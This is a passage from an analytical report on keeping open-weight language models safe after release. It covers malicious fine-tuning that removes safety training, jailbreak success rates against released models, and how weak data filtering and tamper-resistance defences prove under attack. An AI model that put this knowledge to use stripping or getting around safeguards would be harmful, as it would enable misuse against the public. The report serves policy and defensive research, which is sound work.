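ROOST (2025) named two such tools, Osprey and Coop, among its priorities for 2026. Osprey is for investigating and responding to incidents, and Coop is meant to become a complete system for moderating content with human reviewers. A small company that combined them with a guard model would have rough equivalents of a blue team's detection rules, searchable records and analysts' screens. ROOST designed the tools mainly for platforms that moderate users' posts, so somebody would have to adapt them to catch, for example, a prompt injection against an email assistant.

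ROOST also tries to connect the people who make guard models with those who use them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* says the company worked with ROOST for months on the model and released it as a preview to collect feedback. At the same time, ROOST opened a community for guard models. It later held a hackathon on gpt-oss-safeguard with Hugging Face, and ROOST's *Open Collaboration in Action* describes the event. OpenAI has also published safety policies for teenagers through the community that deployers can translate and extend.

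This is closer to purple teaming than publishing a filter without follow-up, because defenders can tell the developer what failed, and OpenAI has committed to using their feedback in later releases. No known results show how often it has done so. The deployers who join such a community are also likely to be the more capable ones. The clinic's staff probably will not attend a hackathon, so ROOST will reach them only if a supplier builds ROOST's tools into a product they already use.

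### Duties after release

Current rules deal mostly with what developers must test and report. Under the Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act, as Tse and colleagues summarise it, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, and track and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. But developers can report only the incidents they hear about. Someone who modifies a model takes on the provider's duties only if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A small company that lightly retrains a model and publishes the result may therefore not have to test it again.

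In China, a national standards committee has called on developers and open-source communities to tell users what security responsibilities come with a downloaded model. A clinic that downloads a model would then at least know that it is responsible for monitoring and repairing it. Tse and colleagues still consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a released model for harmful purposes.

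Rules for ordinary products set stricter deadlines. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, describes European reporting duties that became binding in September 2026 for products already on the market. Companies must report vulnerabilities and incidents in stages, at 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days. It is unclear how far these duties apply to freely published weights. They also concern notifying the authorities, which a company can do on time while thousands of copies remain unrepaired.

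None of these rules makes anyone responsible for checking that a fix works on the copies people use. A law could more easily assign that task to large cloud hosts than to developers, since hosts have the copies, the logs and a business relationship with the deployers. This would still not cover small organisations that run their own copies. For them, a developer could publish a short test for each fix, containing some attacks and some harmless requests, which the organisation or its supplier could run. Anyone could also use those attacks on copies without the fix, so the developer would have to wait until the main hosts had updated before publishing the test.

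A developer can also do more of the testing and repair before it releases the weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Selected security partners tested it in controlled settings, then more people got access through a hosted service, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. During the hosted stage, a developer can see attacks, retrain the model and repeat the attacks on the only version that exists. If someone finds a flaw a week after the weights are published, repairing it will still depend on deployers hearing about the fix and installing it.

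## Safeguards that the holder of the weights can remove

Purple teaming relies on defenders being able to make repairs that an attacker can't simply undo. An intruder on an organisation's network may switch off some of its defences, but the defenders might notice and reverse the change. Someone who downloads a model's weights to get harmful output isn't breaking into anybody's system, so there is no intrusion for defenders to notice or reverse.

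A person who runs a model on their own computer controls all of its defences, so they can leave out the guard model and remove the safety training. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users don't need the skill to do this, because a capable team can publish an altered copy for anyone to download. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people have already made thousands of language models with disabled safeguards. A safeguard in the weights therefore has to resist removal by the most skilled person willing to publish an altered copy.

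Before releasing a model's weights, the developer has to put in place any defence against anyone who could use them to remove its safeguards. Until release, there is only one version of the model, which the developer's red team can attack and its other staff can repair.

### Scale AI's comparison of models as released

Scale AI, which sells red teaming to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, tested six models in September 2026. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the test's 1,849 prompts, all written by people. They cover eight kinds of attacker capability, such as scouting a network or stealing data, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Each prompt was a single message. A language model judged the answers and counted an answer as a violation if it served an attack and was specific enough to act on.

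The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts, or about 810. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and two stayed under 1%. The 44% is one model's result, the highest of the six, and not an average for open-weight models. Scale AI benefits when companies worry about what their models will answer, though Oathout and colleagues use the result partly to argue against excessive caution. They write that if a closed model refuses to explain a common security tool, a developer loses help and an attacker turns to a more permissive model.

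The test covered the models as released. The 44% is a starting point for a person with the weights, who can alter the model, while a user of a closed model has to get past defences that its operator controls. The comparison therefore probably understates the difference in what the two kinds of model can be made to answer. It doesn't measure how useful the answers are, since a specific answer may still not work.

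### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how dangerous an altered copy could become. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI investigated that danger by altering the model as an attacker might. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They made a copy that refused almost no unsafe requests and trained other copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release any of these copies.

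To judge how dangerous the altered model was, the researchers compared it with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers also compared the altered model with open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba to see how much it added to what people could already download.

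The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It also remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. The altered model scored about the same as o3 on these tests and three to five points higher than a DeepSeek model with web access. On most of OpenAI's own tests, however, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

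In cybersecurity, the altered model scored no higher than o3, and none of the models could complete a simulated network attack without hints. The extra training barely helped, partly because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Its failures were mostly general ones, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, so misuse was limited here by the model's ability rather than by its safety training.

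OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in either field. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

This was a much better basis for the decision than a refusal rate, but it showed only what OpenAI's own attackers had managed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their software tools simple, so others might get more out of the model. They did not alter the rival open-weight models, which probably made gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision, although SecureBio provided some outside evidence.

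The result also becomes outdated, because anyone can still run the weights from August 2025, now with the tools and data of late 2026. Even so, few developers have tested as thoroughly as OpenAI. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing maliciously retrained copies before release.

OpenAI's test also exposed a weak defence. The company had filtered gpt-oss's training data, roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this filter, and the two did about equally well in biology. In a purple team exercise, the defenders would adjust the filter and repeat the attack, but here that would have meant retraining the model from the beginning.

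### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Data filtering is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous material. A user who removes a model's refusals can get the knowledge behind them, but has to supply any knowledge the model never learned.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their filter first searched each document for terms associated with biological threats. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained fewer than two such terms and were kept without further checks. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then checked some of the remaining documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

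The researchers measured the result with fairly harmless questions that stand in for knowledge about biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so a model could do well without knowing any biology. They therefore first removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

Compared with an unfiltered model, the filtered models did far worse on the unwanted subjects and about as well on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with about 300 million tokens of relevant text (a token is a word or part of a word). The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the other methods.

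Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training text, and this attack took 17 hours on two data-centre chips. O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle would be finding suitable text. The research dataset and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to obtain, though nobody has measured how much harder.

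Filtering also doesn't stop a user from supplying the information at run time. When the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer before the question, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, an additional safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text. If the information is easy to find, the model may add little, since the user could read the information without help. The danger is greater when a user has scattered documents and needs a capable model to make sense of them.

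The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering training data as more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. A model doesn't need rare facts to write abuse, for example. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so a filter strict enough to hinder an attacker might also make the model useless to a security team.

### Filtering results from 2026

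In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring field. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. It did about as well as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

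The factor of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model had learned, not how much more effort an attacker would need to teach it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured that effort more directly. They also filtered out medical documents, but at regular intervals during training they used some of the removed documents to push the model away from medical knowledge. They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the amounts relative to ordinary document filtering.

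| Model size (parameters) | Filtering words and phrases | Suppression after training | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 13.5 times |
| 1,030 million | 2.2 times | 1.5 times | 20.4 times |

DETER's advantage grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger. The protection was still small in absolute terms. The largest DETER model caught up after about 2.1 million tokens of medical text, roughly 0.01% of the amount in its original training. It also lost more of its knowledge of biology than a model with document filtering alone, so a developer would give up some useful knowledge.

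With document filtering alone, the largest model caught up after 100,000 tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 300 million. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical writing, and a model can learn a field's vocabulary and style long before it can answer questions about the field. In their tests, the DETER models still did worse on medical questions after catching up on text prediction. A developer who quotes only one of the two token counts could make filtering seem nearly useless or very strong.

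All three studies used small models and stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. A frontier developer would have to repeat the work at a much larger scale, and might not discover that the filter had failed until the end of an expensive training run. It can test the filter on small models first, but OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that a plausible filter can make no visible difference.

### Training meant to resist tampering

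In 2024, researchers proposed several ways to make safeguards survive later changes to the weights. One prominent method, TAR, simulates such changes during training and adjusts the model so that they are less likely to remove the safeguards. The aim was to make removing a safeguard almost as expensive as training a new model. If this had worked, developers could have protected a finished model without filtering its training data and retraining from scratch.

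*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that the inventors of defences against harmful training often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers later attacked these defences, the best held for only several hundred training steps. The inventors had usually tested a narrow range of attacks, and small changes to an attack could make a large difference.

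Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test for these defences. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some with defences already built in, and used a program to search for the most effective version of each attack. A damaged model might agree to a harmful request and then produce nonsense, so they counted only attacks that reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with 1 the most harmful, and every model scored at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

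TAR did slightly better than the other defences. It lowered the worst score of a Llama 3 model from 0.88 to 0.76, but the model's score on the general knowledge test fell from about 45% to 18%. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and the rest from answers in the wrong format. A developer would be unlikely to publish a model that had lost this much ability for a small gain in protection.

Hossain and colleagues also ran something close to a purple team exercise. They chose a deliberately weak attack, adjusted two defences to resist it, and then searched for new attacks on the adjusted models. One defence reduced the score of the model Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under weak attacks, but no version of either defence kept the score below 0.82 under full-strength attacks.

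These defences may therefore be useful against careless changes or a half-hearted attacker. A clinic that retrains a model on harmless appointment messages would benefit if the model kept more of its refusals. But none of the methods in this test would stop a determined person with the weights. Most of the models had at most 8 billion parameters, though models with 32 and 70 billion were just as vulnerable in preliminary tests. Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that teach a model to refuse, so their results don't apply to data filtering.

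### Release, staged release or withholding

No current safeguard reliably works once an attacker has the weights, so the main protection is the developer's decision about who gets them. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones according to risk. If even altered copies pose an acceptable risk, the model is in the green zone and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages or restrict access, for example to approved researchers. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release.

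Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits than for a hosted model and an overall judgement that also considers how well society could cope with misuse. For instance, a model that can provide some dangerous biological information poses less risk if DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. This approach is reasonable, but two developers could reach opposite decisions from the same test results, and a developer eager to publish would have many ways to justify doing so.

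Comparing a new model only with those already available also allows small increases in danger to add up. Suppose that a capability becomes dangerous at a score of 80 and the best open-weight model scores 60. If developers may publish any model that scores up to 4 points higher than the best one available, the fifth release can reach 80 even though each added at most 4 points. Wallace and colleagues warned of this in 2025 and advised developers to consider a model's absolute danger as well.

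Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to KIberblick's German article *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company presented the model on 14 August but held back the weights because the model's ability to find security flaws had grown more than planned. It scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting such flaws, compared with 24.4 for the previous version. Z.AI published the weights on 28 August. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), quotes the company as saying that it had added two weeks of safety evaluation. The licence requires a security review only for organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service, so the requirement doesn't cover individual attackers.

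A month later, researchers at Anthropic tested the published model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in this comparison. Stronger refusals would have done little to stop someone who alters the weights. The more serious finding is that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Two weeks may be enough to test such a model again, but probably not to train one of that size on different data.

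Staging can also give other people time to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with similar abilities, to selected defenders instead of the public. Anthropic says the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 came out about five months later. Withholding a model postpones the danger until somebody else publishes a comparable one. The delay is valuable mainly if defenders use it to repair software.

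### What a developer gives up by withholding

Open weights have benefits that count against withholding them. A hospital can keep its patients' records in-house and adapt a model to a language that large developers neglect. Smaller companies can build products without depending on a few suppliers. Security teams can run a capable model on their own systems, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 may help defenders as well as attackers. Hossain and colleagues could not have tested 21 models for tampering without published weights, and O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models so that others could study them.

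Staged release preserves some of these benefits. Approved researchers can examine the model early, though the developer chooses them and may prefer friendly ones. The hospital has to wait for the weights, and a company that wants to compete with the developer may never get early access.

If a new model is barely more capable than those already available, publishing it adds little danger but also little benefit, since the hospital could probably use one of the others. A far more capable model offers more to both the hospital and the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as Tse and colleagues summarise it, says that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. Even if that is true of most models, it can be false of a particular one, so a developer needs a worst-case test of the model it plans to publish.

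A developer may eventually be able to publish only part of a model. Tse and colleagues describe early work that confines selected abilities to separate modules during training, so that the developer can release the model without them. A hospital could then download a model without the module for dangerous biology, while approved laboratories used the complete model through a hosted service. So far, researchers have shown this only in small models.
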